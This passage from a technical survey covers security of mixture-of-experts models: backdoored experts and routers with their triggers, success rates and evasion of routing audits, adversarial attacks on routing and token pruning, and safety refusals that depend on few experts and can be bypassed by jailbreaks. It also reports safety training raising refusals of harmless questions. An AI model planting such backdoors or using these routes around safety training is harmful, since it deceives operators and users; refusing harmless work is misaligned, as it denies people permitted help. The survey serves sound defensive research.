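Experts that the router rarely selects therefore seem like good places to hide a malicious change. Research on shrinking MoE models supports this. *FN-Prune* (2026) notes that how often a router selects an expert predicts fairly well how much damage removing it causes, and *REAP the Experts* (2025) kept accuracy high after removing the experts that contribute least to a layer's output. If removing an expert doesn't visibly lower a model's scores, changing it may not visibly affect them either.

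Normal tests also lack the trigger. Wang and colleagues ran each of three backdoored models on 2,464 trigger-free inputs, including code, long documents and text in 15 languages. The attacker's response appeared in one of the 7,392 runs.

But choosing rarely used experts matters less than this argument suggests. Wang and colleagues repeated their attack with experts that the model used rarely, moderately often or very often, and with randomly chosen ones. The models' scores on clean inputs were similar in every case. Rarely used experts mainly made the attack more reliable. When the goal was to make Mixtral insult the user, the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time with rarely used experts and 84.5% with the busiest. When the task was classifying news articles, the busiest experts worked just as well.

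In another test, the router rarely chose OLMoE's two altered experts for general instructions, but they were the two most used experts in a summarization task, where it chose them for 72% and 55% of tokens. The summaries were no worse than those of a benign fine-tuned model, and the trigger still worked in 499 of 500 cases on general instructions. A heavily used expert can therefore hide a backdoor if its altered behaviour depends on the trigger.

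### Triggers that activate prepared experts

BadMoE leaves the router unchanged. Wang and colleagues state that they froze it, although *Trigger the Straggler* describes the attack as altering the router too. They looked for a pair of tokens that the existing router already sends to the chosen experts, then fine-tuned those experts and the attention weights to produce the attacker's output when the pair appears. In all 2,400 triggered inputs that they checked afterwards, at least one trigger token reached an altered expert. The rest of the text mostly kept its usual routes. Averaged over whole prompts, the router's probability for the pair of altered experts rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

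The attack succeeded in 97.8 to 100% of cases on five tasks: two kinds of film-review classification, news classification, inserting an insult and refusing a request. It was less reliable at changing the predicted emotion of a tweet, succeeding in 61.6% of cases for Mixtral, 76.3% for OLMoE and 92.6% for DeepSeek-MoE. In the classification tasks, the accuracy of Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE on clean inputs stayed within a percentage point of that of benign fine-tuned versions.

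To check that the altered experts caused the behaviour, the researchers replaced them with the originals. The attack's success rate fell from at least 98% to zero in 200 tests on each model, while replacing two other experts made no difference. Forcing ordinary inputs through the altered experts never produced the attacker's response, so the backdoor needs the trigger as well as those experts.

The large activations in this attack appear after selection. In DeepSeek-MoE, the trigger raised the share of tokens that used one altered expert from 3.0% to 7.6%. When that expert was selected, the average size of its output rose from 0.30 to 4.57. Nothing in the study suggests that the trigger tokens needed unusually large hidden states to reach the altered experts.

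Redirecting tokens to particular experts may add less to the attack than its success rates suggest. Simpler backdoors with fixed trigger phrases often worked about as well in the same models. BadMoE's clearest advantage was against a filter that deletes words that make a sentence harder to predict. On Mixtral, the filter cut the success rate of a backdoor with a fixed rare phrase from 97.5% to 36.5%, but cut BadMoE's only from 100% to 96%. This advantage came mostly from the trigger's wording, because a trigger optimised in the same way also survived the filter when the researchers fine-tuned all the experts instead of two.

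BadSwitch relies more heavily on routing. Zhao and colleagues measured which experts' gradients (the adjustments that training would make) differed most between triggered and clean inputs. They restricted triggered inputs to the most sensitive experts in each layer, three times as many as the router normally selects. On Switch Transformer, the attack succeeded 90.4% of the time in film-review classification, compared with 53.4% and 42.0% for two random groups of experts.

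BadSwitch barely changed Switch Transformer's accuracy on clean film reviews, but it lowered QwenMoE's accuracy on clean news articles from 88.9% to 75.0%. An ordinary test would probably reveal a drop that large.

The restriction on triggered inputs also has to operate while the model is in use. A standard router doesn't check for a trigger and switch to a shorter list of experts, so the attacker needs control over the serving code as well as the weights. When Wang and colleagues retested BadSwitch with ordinary routing, its success rate was between 0 and 15.7%. Both teams used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which allows a rough comparison:

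| Task on DeepSeek-MoE-16B | Success reported by Zhao and colleagues | Success with ordinary routing |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 9.3% |
| News articles | 100% | 1.1% |

Wang and colleagues had to adapt the attack to their setup, so other differences may explain part of the gap. But the gap is still too large to treat BadSwitch as a threat from downloaded weights alone.

### Sending the work to one GPU

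Load Hijack needs no special serving code and leaves every expert unchanged. When the trigger precedes a text, the altered router sends the text's tokens to experts that share a GPU. In tests of Mixtral, Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE on four collections of text, the target experts received 92.3 to 95.6% of the assignments from triggered inputs. Without the trigger, their share stayed within 1.1 percentage points of its value in the original model.

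The timing test ran Mixtral on four GPUs, with two experts per layer on each. If both of the experts chosen for every token are on the same GPU, that GPU receives four times the average load, which is the maximum possible. The attack reached 3.78 times. An attacker who poisons the checkpoint chooses which GPU to overload, unlike one who overloads an unmodified model with repeated tokens.

The 99th percentile of time to first token, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, rose to 1.43 times normal. Throughput, the work completed per second, fell to 0.86 times normal. These effects are small compared with the imbalance in expert assignments. The target GPU received about 49 times as many as a comparison GPU, but its processors were only 1.6 times as busy, probably because much of a GPU's work, such as attention, does not depend on the router.

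The attacker must know which GPU will hold each expert before publishing the model, and that placement must stay fixed. In the tests, the software assigned experts to GPUs in numerical order, which is easy to predict. *Trigger the Straggler* excludes unknown placements and systems that move experts during use, so its results don't show how well the attack works against an operator who rebalances experts.

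The altered router also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising perplexity by 34% for Mixtral, 19% for Qwen1.5-MoE and 3% for OLMoE. Mixtral's scores on two multiple-choice tests barely changed, while Qwen1.5-MoE lost about four percentage points on each. An operator would notice the difference by comparing Mixtral's perplexity with that of the original, but probably not by looking only at benchmark scores.

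### A backdoor that wakes in large batches

Capacity Overflow combines two changes that cancel each other out. When an image has a small bright patch in the corner, an early MoE layer pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen class. The experts in a later MoE layer, called the neutralizer layer, remove this effect. The backdoor activates when these experts reach capacity and many tokens, which represent pieces of the image, skip them.

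Batch size alone would not cause this, because an expert's capacity grows with the batch. The switch is in the code that the attacker supplies with the model, which lowers the slack for large batches. Zou and colleagues leave the factor k out of the capacity formula, so with 196 tokens per image and eight experts, each expert has the following number of places:

| Images in the batch | Slack | Places per expert | Places per image |
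|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.8 | 627 | 19.6 |
| 128 | 0.8 | 2,509 | 19.6 |
| 128 | 0.3 | 941 | 7.4 |

The supplied code also changes which tokens the neutralizer drops. Instead of keeping the most important ones, it drops them first.

The researchers tested two vision models, V-MoE and Swin-MoE, on images of everyday objects and traffic signs. The trigger worked in 3.1 to 8.9% of cases with at most 32 images in a batch, and in 76 to 87% with 128. Accuracy on clean images was at most 1.3 percentage points lower than in an unmodified model.

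Another experiment confirms that slack, rather than batch size itself, triggers the attack. With the batch fixed at 64 images, V-MoE's success rate was 8.9% at a slack of 0.8 with the standard drop order, and 87.0% at a slack of 0.3 with the altered order. These are the same rates as in the small-batch and large-batch tests. The drop order matters too, especially for Swin-MoE, where the altered order raised the success rate from 42.0% to 83.6% at a slack of 0.3 and from 3.1% to 34.3% at 0.8. The supplied code would therefore also have to use the standard order in small batches to keep the attack well hidden.

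Security tests usually use small batches because many detection methods examine one image at a time or work on a small fixed set. The neutralizer then has enough places, and the model gives nearly normal answers even to images with the trigger. Zou and colleagues tried four established defences on every combination of model and dataset, and two newer ones on V-MoE. None identified the backdoor, but it was dormant in every test. It is unknown whether the same methods would find it in large batches.

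The study covers only image classifiers. Language models that never drop tokens don't have the switch that this attack needs.

### Checking the code and the weights

Running downloaded weights in trusted serving code should stop two of these attacks, BadSwitch and Capacity Overflow. The best evidence is the retest of BadSwitch. Nobody tested this defence against Capacity Overflow, but that attack's success rate stayed below 5% at the normal slack of 1.05 in all four combinations of model and dataset. An operator who fixes the slack at 1.05 for every batch size removes the condition that activates the backdoor. BadMoE and Load Hijack would still work because they need only the altered weights.

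*SEAL* (2026) points out that a checksum, a short code computed from a file, shows whether weights have changed. This protects against someone tampering with a trusted publisher's file, but not against a malicious publisher, because the checksum will match the poisoned file.

In tests on Mixtral, Wang and colleagues could identify both of BadMoE's altered experts by comparing the weights with those of the original model. They could not tell from the size of the changes whether the changes were malicious, because benign fine-tuning of the same experts produced changes of almost the same size. Restoring the original experts removes the backdoor but also discards any useful training those experts received.

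### Auditing routing statistics

BadMoE barely shows up in routing statistics. Wang and colleagues counted how often the models used each expert on 800 film reviews that all contained the trigger. The altered experts were still used less often than the median expert, because the trigger is only two tokens long.

They also tested whether an auditor with the original model could distinguish BadMoE from benign fine-tuning. The table gives the chance that each measure ranks a backdoored example above a benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

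| Change measured relative to the original model | Score |
|---|---|
| Router probabilities | 0.43 |
| Which experts the router selects | 0.49 |
| Size of the experts' outputs | 0.88 |

With a threshold on output size, the audit flagged 55% of the backdoored examples and 1% of the benign ones. Picking out individual triggered inputs was much harder, with a combined score of 0.58.

Load Hijack has a much larger effect on routing, but only when the trigger is present, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would see nearly normal expert use. *Trigger the Straggler* recommends auditing a checkpoint's routing before use but tests only the monitoring of live traffic. Zhao and colleagues tested two defenses against BadSwitch, a text filter and further training on clean data, but the attack's success rates remained at 65 to 94%. They did not test a routing audit.

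An operator could disable rarely used experts without looking for a backdoor. Removing them reduced BadMoE's success rate to zero but also damaged the models badly. Mixtral's average response quality fell from 5.9 to 3.3 out of 10, and OLMoE's summarization score fell from 31.6 to 5.9. Keeping the experts' weights but rerouting their tokens did less harm and left success rates of 18% for Mixtral and 0.5% for OLMoE. Neither method would reliably disable an altered expert that is used often in the operator's traffic, like the pair in the summarization test.

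### Testing and monitoring under real conditions

Zou and colleagues recommend testing models at several batch sizes and capacity limits, including settings that force the model to drop tokens, but they did not try this. Running ordinary test images in batches of 128 would not be enough, because those images don't contain the trigger. The operator would need to search for triggers while the backdoor is active, or at least check whether the same image gets different answers in small and large batches.

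*Trigger the Straggler* does test load monitoring. The monitor adds up each GPU's expert assignments over 24 prompts and raises an alarm if the busiest GPU has more than 1.3 times the average:

| Share of requests with the trigger | Busiest GPU, relative to the average | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | No |
| 10% | 1.21 | No |
| 30% | 1.80 | Yes |
| All | 3.78 | Yes |

The alarm also went off at 20%. An attacker can stay below the threshold by sending fewer triggered requests, but this reduces the imbalance and so limits the damage. A threshold of 1.3 may be too low for larger systems. Li, Wang and So's measurements on 16 GPUs imply that the busiest GPU often has about 2.4 times the average load in a single step of ordinary traffic, although adding up the load over 24 prompts would smooth out some of that variation.

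After an alarm, the operator can retrain the router on ordinary text with a load-balancing penalty, without knowing the trigger. This lowered the target experts' share of triggered assignments from 94.5% to 24.3%, close to the original 24.5%. Retraining took 2.8 hours, but perplexity remained 23% above the original model's. Restoring the original router would avoid this increase if the operator has a copy.

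Moving experts to different GPUs is an obvious defence against Load Hijack, but the researchers didn't test it. Arithmetic suggests it would reduce the problem without eliminating it. If an operator shuffled Mixtral's experts at random among four GPUs in each layer, the two target experts would share a GPU in about one layer in seven. In the other layers, two GPUs would each do nearly half the work, or about 1.9 times the average, instead of one GPU doing 3.8 times the average.

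## Perturbed images, expert routing and token pruning

An attacker can control images more finely than text because pixel values can shift by tiny amounts. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, uses gradients from a copy of the model to adjust every pixel slightly in the most harmful direction. It repeats this step many times and keeps every pixel within a set distance of its original value. A common limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, and changes this small are hard to see.

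This makes vision models good for testing whether changing a selection also changes the answer. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Some send the tokens to experts, and others discard tokens that seem unimportant.

### Routing changes that did little harm

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, attacked V-MoE, one of the two models that later served as targets for the Capacity Overflow backdoor. Half of its feed-forward layers are MoE layers, in which each token uses 2 of 32 experts. The researchers compared the experts chosen for each token before the attack (set A) with those chosen afterwards (set B):

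routing change = 1 − (experts in both sets) / (experts in either set)

If a token's routing changes from experts 3 and 7 to experts 3 and 12, the two sets share one of three distinct experts, so the routing change is 0.67. The researchers averaged this value over all tokens in a layer.

The routing change in one layer reached about 0.2 with PGD and about 0.5 with AutoPGD, a stronger version that tunes its own step size. Yet AutoPGD caused only slightly more wrong answers than PGD. V-MoE still made fewer errors under attack than a dense vision transformer with the same basic design.

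The comparison slightly favours V-MoE, which was more accurate on clean images (17.8% errors compared with 19.3%) and used 39% more computation per image than the dense model. But a larger dense model that roughly matched V-MoE's accuracy needed twice the computation of the smaller one, so V-MoE offered more robustness for the computation it used.

Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts on either side of a routing boundary give similar outputs. They analyse a simplified layer that runs every expert and weights the outputs smoothly. With two experts, the part of their bound on the layer's sensitivity that comes from the router works out to

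p · (1 − p) · |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| · |s₁ − s₂|

where p is the first expert's weight, f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the experts' outputs, and s₁ and s₂ are their router vectors. The factor p · (1 − p) peaks at the boundary, where p is one half, and almost disappears when the router strongly prefers one expert. Even at the boundary, the whole term is zero if the experts agree. Making the input vector longer usually doesn't help an attacker, because it pushes p towards 0 or 1.

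The harm from a discontinuity in routing is therefore limited by how much the experts on either side of it differ. The evidence for this is indirect, because Puigcerver and colleagues inferred that the experts were similar from the model's accuracy, without comparing the experts' outputs. Their attacks also aimed to cause wrong answers, so the routing changes were side effects. They tried adding the load-balancing loss to the attack's objective, which might overload some experts and make them drop tokens, but this gave the attacker no significant advantage.

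In their theory, whether sparse models are more robust depends on the data. Linear experts can be less sensitive than a single linear model by a factor of √E, or about 5.7 for 32 experts, if each expert handles data from its own perpendicular set of directions. But if every input x has the same target value as its opposite, −x, the best single linear model is a flat line, which no perturbation can affect, while two experts that each see one half of the data learn slopes that an attacker can exploit. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) similarly finds that sparse experts can resist noise better than a dense model while the routing stays correct, but may do worse when an input reaches a specialised expert that is wrong for it.

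### Attacking the router and the experts separately

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, designed separate perturbations to attack the router and the experts. Their main model classifies small CIFAR-10 images using four experts, each a complete image classifier, and the router sends the whole image to one of them. Switching experts therefore replaces most of the model, whereas in V-MoE it replaces part of one layer.

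To attack the router, the researchers looked for a perturbation that would change its decision while the experts still received the clean image. To attack the experts, they held the router's weights fixed. They then gave the finished image to the complete model. The table shows accuracy under PGD with a limit of 8/255:

| Training | Clean images | Whole model attacked | Experts attacked | Router attacked |
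|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 52.5% | 3.1% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.1% | 53.7% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| RT-ER | 77.8% | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.3% |

In the standard model, the experts were much more vulnerable to attack than the router, though attacking the router on CIFAR-10 still lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points. The same was true on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, where accuracy fell from 82.1% to 29.2% when the attack targeted the experts and to 59.0% when it targeted the router. The researchers attribute the difference to the experts' greater complexity.

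The 52.5% accuracy under the whole-model attack overstates the model's robustness. An attacker targeting the whole model could use the images that reduced accuracy to 3.1%, so PGD must have missed much better attacks, probably because gradients cannot pass through the choice of a single expert. Replacing that choice with a smooth average while designing the attack lowered accuracy only to 46.0%, but AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, lowered it to 14.3%. Discontinuous selection can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, because a gradient-based search can miss the most damaging changes to an image.

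An attack can also succeed without changing which experts are selected. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) strengthened the routers of an image classifier and then attacked it. Every expert choice stayed the same in 76% of cases, but the model still gave a wrong answer in more than half of those.

### Training the runner-up

Adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to a model's training data, was unstable for the CIFAR-10 model. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by more than 20 percentage points between epochs 80 and 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Zhang, Xu and colleagues trace the drop to the router, which began sending perturbed images to an expert that had not become robust to them.

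Their method, RT-ER, also trains the expert with the second-highest router weight:

loss = error of the whole model on the perturbed image + β · (change in the second expert's output)

The second term measures how far the perturbation moves that expert's output from its output on the clean image. If an attack makes the router switch to the runner-up, the image then reaches an expert that can also resist the attack. The main results use β = 6, but setting β = 9 reduced the model to guessing.

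RT-ER lowered clean accuracy by 14.3 percentage points compared with standard training, although most of that loss also occurred with ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, RT-ER's accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 44.2% for the earlier method from *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training*.

To recover the lost accuracy, the researchers averaged the outputs of a standard MoE model and a robust one, giving the robust model 70% of the weight. When they trained the two models together, clean accuracy rose to 92.3%, and accuracy was 74.6% under PGD and 54.6% under AutoAttack. An AutoAttack aimed only at the standard model lowered accuracy further, to 45.6%. The combination also requires running both models on every image.

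### Steering an input to the worst expert

A stronger attack on the router reverses the finding that experts are the weaker part. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that recognises human actions in short videos and chooses one of four experts. The model had already received ordinary adversarial training, and its accuracy on clean videos was about 49%.

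Their attack steers each video towards the expert that the router considers least suitable. It also searches for directions in which the router's output changes most for a given change in the input, and adapts the size of its steps to each frame. The table compares standard PGD with these purpose-built attacks, again with a limit of 8/255:

| Target of the attack | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the purpose-built attack |
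|---|---|---|
| Router | 42.2% | 18.1% |
| Experts | 32.0% | 28.1% |
| Whole model | 22.1% | 15.1% |
| Router and whole model together | – | 5.0% |

The router appears more robust than the experts under PGD, but less robust under the purpose-built attacks. The combined attack does the most damage because it sends the video to an unsuitable expert and also disrupts that expert.

This result is compatible with the 2022 study because two experts may agree near the boundary between them, where small accidental routing changes tend to occur, and still differ greatly elsewhere. Puigcerver and colleagues make the same point, noting that a model whose experts were interchangeable everywhere would be no better than a dense one. An attacker who can choose the replacement expert therefore has more power than one who can only disturb the routing.

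Wang, Liu and colleagues also propose a defence that, in each training epoch, first trains the router to give stable outputs, then the experts that the router picks under attack, and finally the whole model. Accuracy rose from 18.2% to 51.9% under the router attack and from 6.2% to 34.0% under the combined attack. It also rose from 21.4% to 34.3% under AutoAttack, so the benefit isn't limited to the attacks used to design the defence. Clean accuracy rose from 49.2% with ordinary adversarial training to 54.3%, but this comparison doesn't show how the defence affects clean accuracy relative to a standard model.

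### Making every token look important

Some vision transformers save computation by discarding unimportant tokens as an image passes through the layers. Simple images need fewer tokens than complicated ones. In *DeSparsify*, Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024) attacked three such methods, aiming to make the model keep every token while still giving the right answer.

One of them, Adaptive Token Sampling (ATS), gives each token a score, with all the scores adding up to one. It lines the scores up end to end and takes samples at evenly spaced points along the line. If several samples land on the same token, ATS keeps that token once. With four tokens, the sampling points are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875:

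| Scores | Tokens sampled | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 2 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

The attacker therefore searches for a perturbation that evens out the scores and penalizes changes to the model's prediction. The attack uses different targets for the other two methods. AdaViT uses small decision networks to keep or drop each token, and the attack pushes every decision towards "keep". A-ViT adds up a halting score for each token, layer by layer, and drops the token when the total gets close to one, so the attack holds those scores near zero.

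This attack succeeds when no token clearly outscores the others, whereas most of the attacks discussed so far try to get particular items selected. Large activations could be counterproductive here, because ATS scores each token in proportion to the attention it receives multiplied by the length of its value vector (the information that attention would pass on). A token with a very long value vector would collect most of the samples, and the model would keep fewer tokens. When Yehezkel and colleagues tried an older attack that enlarges activations throughout the model, computation barely changed under ATS and fell by 8% under A-ViT.

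The next table gives the computation for their own attack on DeiT-s, a small vision transformer, in billions of arithmetic operations per image. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 16/255.

| Method | Clean image | Attacked image | No tokens discarded | Increase from the attack | Accuracy, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 3.09 | 4.20 | 4.6 | 36% | 88.5% / 88.2% |
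| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 4.6 | 45% | 83.6% / 82.5% |
| A-ViT | 3.57 | 4.60 | 4.6 | 29% | 92.8% / 91.8% |

*DeSparsify* describes the ATS result as a 74% increase, but 74% is the share of the savings that the attack removes. A-ViT lost all its savings, probably because its halting score depends on a single entry in each token's representation.

The effect on hardware was smaller or less certain. Under ATS, memory use rose by 37% and processing time by only 8%. Energy use rose by 73%, but this measurement seems noisy, since a perturbation twice as large increased computation further yet raised energy use by only 25%. The other two methods set unwanted tokens to zero without removing them, so their savings in these tests are only theoretical.

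Preparing an attacked image took 11 to 22 seconds. A single perturbation for all images is more convenient but removed only 14 to 25% of the savings. Attacks designed for one method mostly failed against the others, unless the attacker trained the perturbation on all three methods.

The proposed defence limits the number of tokens in each layer to the average for ordinary images. If too many tokens remain, the model drops either the lowest-ranked ones or a random selection. For ATS, dropping the lowest-ranked tokens reduced the computation for the attacked image from 4.20 to 3.17, close to the normal 3.09, and raised clean accuracy from 88.6% to 88.9%. Dropping tokens at random reduced the computation to 3.04 but lowered clean accuracy to 87.4%.

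Yehezkel and colleagues report accuracy under this defence only for clean images. On an attacked image, the scores are nearly equal, so the limit may remove tokens that the model needs, and the attack would then cause errors instead of slowing the model down.

### When the number of tokens is fixed

An attacker can't slow a model this way if it always keeps the same number of tokens, but can change which tokens it keeps. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. FastV reduces these models' computation by keeping only the image tokens that receive the most attention from the last token of the question.

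The researchers added random noise to images and let the models discard tokens as usual, which lowered accuracy. They then used the same noisy images but forced the models to keep the tokens they would have kept for the clean versions. Accuracy returned almost to normal even though the kept tokens still carried the noise, so most of the drop in accuracy came from keeping different tokens.

Their attack perturbs only the least important parts of an image, so that those parts outrank the important ones. It also scrambles the content of the promoted tokens. The table shows accuracy on questions about the objects in an image, with a pixel limit of 32/255:

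| Model | Image | All tokens kept | 20% of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Clean | 97.8% | 88.4% |
| | Random noise | 95.5% | 79.1% |
| | Attacked | 92.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Clean | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| | Random noise | 92.6% | 75.2% |
| | Attacked | 87.5% | 6.1% |

When the model keeps every token, later layers can return their attention to the important parts, but they can't once pruning has removed those parts. Changed selections did much more harm here than in V-MoE, probably because a patch of background can't replace the object in the question, whereas a neighbouring expert can often do much the same job as the one it replaces.

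The full attack pushes unimportant tokens above important ones in the ranking, pair by pair, and it reduced the pruned models' accuracy by 67% on average. A version that just raised the unimportant tokens' scores reduced accuracy by only 17%, because the important tokens could still rank above them.

The attacker doesn't need access to the target model. In another version, the researchers added a border covering about 30% of the image's patches and designed its pattern on a different model. A border designed on LLaVA removed 53% of Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy with token pruning and 14% without it. The border's pixel values were unrestricted, so a person would probably notice it.

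Defences are less developed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried removing the regions that a second model rated most important, since the attack makes unimportant regions look important. With pruning on, this raised accuracy on attacked images from 33.7% to 66.9% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.1% to 65.5%. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) lists newer pruning methods designed for safety or robustness, including one that removes visually misaligned tokens. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that checks the activations of the image encoder and the language model for signs of an attack.

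Operators also need to test models with pruning switched on. Some systems discard more tokens when they are busy, so an image that seems harmless in a test that keeps every token could cause a wrong answer under heavy load.

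## Safety behaviour that depends on a few experts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. In an MoE model, an expert learns from a training example only if the router selects it for that example. Some experts may therefore get much less safety training than others, and the model may be more likely to answer a harmful request that is routed to them. *SAFEx* (2025) and other published work have shown that inputs alone can shift routing in this way. This weakness arises in the developer's own training and does not require a malicious publisher to alter the experts.

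The most direct evidence that safety behaviour depends on a few experts comes from disabling them. *SAFEx* identified 12 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts as important for refusals and stopped the router from selecting them. The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 93.6% to 71.6%. In three other models, disabling two to five experts lowered this share by 20 to 22 percentage points. These are large effects for so few experts, but every model still made more than 70% of its original refusals. The study didn't disable random experts for comparison, but disabling 15 experts chosen less carefully lowered refusals by only 7 points, so the choice of experts matters.

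Jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, reduced the refusal rate of the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B to 45.2%, while the dense model Qwen3-32B still refused 64.8% of the time. *SAFEx* attributes the gap to the MoE design, but the dense model also uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, which may explain part of the gap.

Routing can also drift without a jailbreak. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that even fine-tuning on harmless data changes which experts harmful requests reach. The more the routing drifted, the more unsafe answers the models gave. After fine-tuning on 5,000 dialogue summaries and 500 harmful examples, OLMoE gave unsafe answers to 62% of harmful requests, up from none. Penalising changes in routing during fine-tuning reduced this to 5% and lowered the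 summarisation score by less than half a point.

### Repairing the experts that attacks reach

Ordinary safety training adjusts the router and the experts together, so the model can learn to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse, while the experts that gave harmful answers remain unchanged. A new attack that reaches those experts would still work.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, designed a method, RASA, to prevent this. It targets the experts that successful jailbreaks activate disproportionately. The researchers call these safety-critical experts, a term that others use for nearly the opposite group, the experts that run when a model refuses. RASA alternates between two steps:

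- It freezes the router and trains only the targeted experts, about 10 to 15% of each layer, to refuse. The router can't send the requests elsewhere, so the training has to change those experts.
- It freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a jailbreak like the plain version of the same request, which the model already refuses. This doesn't keep jailbreaks away from the repaired experts, which still run almost as often as before.

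To check whether ordinary training takes the shortcut, Liang and colleagues recorded how the original OLMoE routed jailbreak prompts. They then forced the trained models to use the same routing while reading those prompts. The table gives the share of harmless answers:

| Type of jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary training | With original routing | RASA | With original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
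| Disguised text | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Nested stories | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the original routing removed much of the safety gained from ordinary training, but most of the safety gained from RASA remained. Ordinary training had still repaired the experts to some extent, since more than half of the answers stayed harmless. The comparison also somewhat favours RASA, because ordinary training had changed the routing five to nine times as much, so restoring the old routing was a bigger disruption.

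When Liang and colleagues trained on all three types of jailbreak, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 98 to 100% of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which started at 4 to 9%, reached 100%. With Kim and colleagues' routing penalty, OLMoE gave harmless answers to only 18 to 53%, probably because the penalty preserves the routing of the original model, which was already vulnerable to these jailbreaks.

RASA lowered scores on general benchmarks by at most two percentage points in these tests, but it had a larger effect on unnecessary refusals. Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 24% of harmless questions that merely sounded sensitive, up from 5%. Ordinary safety training raised the same model's rate much further, to between 50% and 97%, depending on which type of jailbreak it was trained on.

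### Shared experts between attacks, and attacks not seen in training

Different jailbreaks partly activate the same experts. Liang and colleagues measured the overlap between two attack types in OLMoE as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.31 to 0.38, about five times the 0.07 expected by chance. For two sets of 128 experts out of 1,024, that is about 61 to 70 shared experts, compared with 16 by chance.

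The chance level of 0.07 assumes that the selected experts are spread evenly across all 16 layers. This was true when the researchers averaged over batches, but in individual training batches, 86 to 96% of the selected experts were in the first four layers. Two random sets with that concentration would overlap by about 0.27, which would account for most of the measured overlap. The researchers don't specify whether they measured the overlap between sets from individual batches or sets averaged over batches.

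Each attack activates many experts that the others don't, so repairing a model against one attack may leave it open to another. Liang and colleagues trained two models on one of three types of jailbreak at a time and tested them on the other two, which gives 12 combinations. The share of harmless answers rose by more than 10 percentage points in only two combinations and fell in six. A defender therefore needs examples of many kinds of attack, and a new kind may still succeed.

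An attack that the researchers built specifically to avoid the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time after RASA, compared with 60% after ordinary training and 85% on the original model. Attacks that adapt over several turns of a conversation remain a problem. OLMoE gave harmless answers to only 20% of these after RASA, and to 45 to 55% after an extended version that takes the earlier turns into account.

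### Safety training in experts that always run

Many recent MoE models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4, also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router does. The layer's output is then

y = Σ Sⱼ(x) + Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where the first sum covers all the shared experts and the second covers only the k experts that the router chose. An attacker who changes the routing changes the second sum but can't remove anything from the first.

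*SEAL* describes a defence that puts safety training in the shared experts. The researchers trained small additions to these experts on 41,251 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair safer than the other. The additions are at most 0.25% of a model's parameters and merge into the existing weights, so they don't slow the model down. The router and the other experts stay unchanged.

The researchers tested four models with 720 direct harmful requests and 720 jailbreaks. They also simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model on 300 harmful examples. The table shows how often the model complied, before and after the defence, and its average score on five general benchmarks:

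| Model | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | Harmful fine-tuning | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% | 69.6 → 69.2 |

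The models lost less than one point on the benchmarks, but these don't measure unnecessary refusals, which were RASA's main drawback. The defence worked well against direct requests but much less well against jailbreaks, which still succeeded 24 to 58% of the time. A shared expert always runs, but jailbreaks can affect it like any other part of the model.

RASA's near-perfect scores aren't directly comparable with the shared experts' results, because RASA was tested on attack types used in its training. The shared experts were trained only on general safety data, so every jailbreak in the test was absent from their training data.

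In another test, the attacker edited the model's weights to remove neurons linked to safety from the routed experts (those that the router chooses between). The defence relies on the shared experts to compensate. It reduced DeepSeekMoE-16B's compliance with direct requests from 74.2% to 13.8%, but raised Qwen3.5's from 5.9% to 13.2%. Qwen3.5's shared expert may be too small to make up for the damage, since it has only 512 internal neurons, compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE. Models without shared experts, such as Mixtral, can't use this defence.

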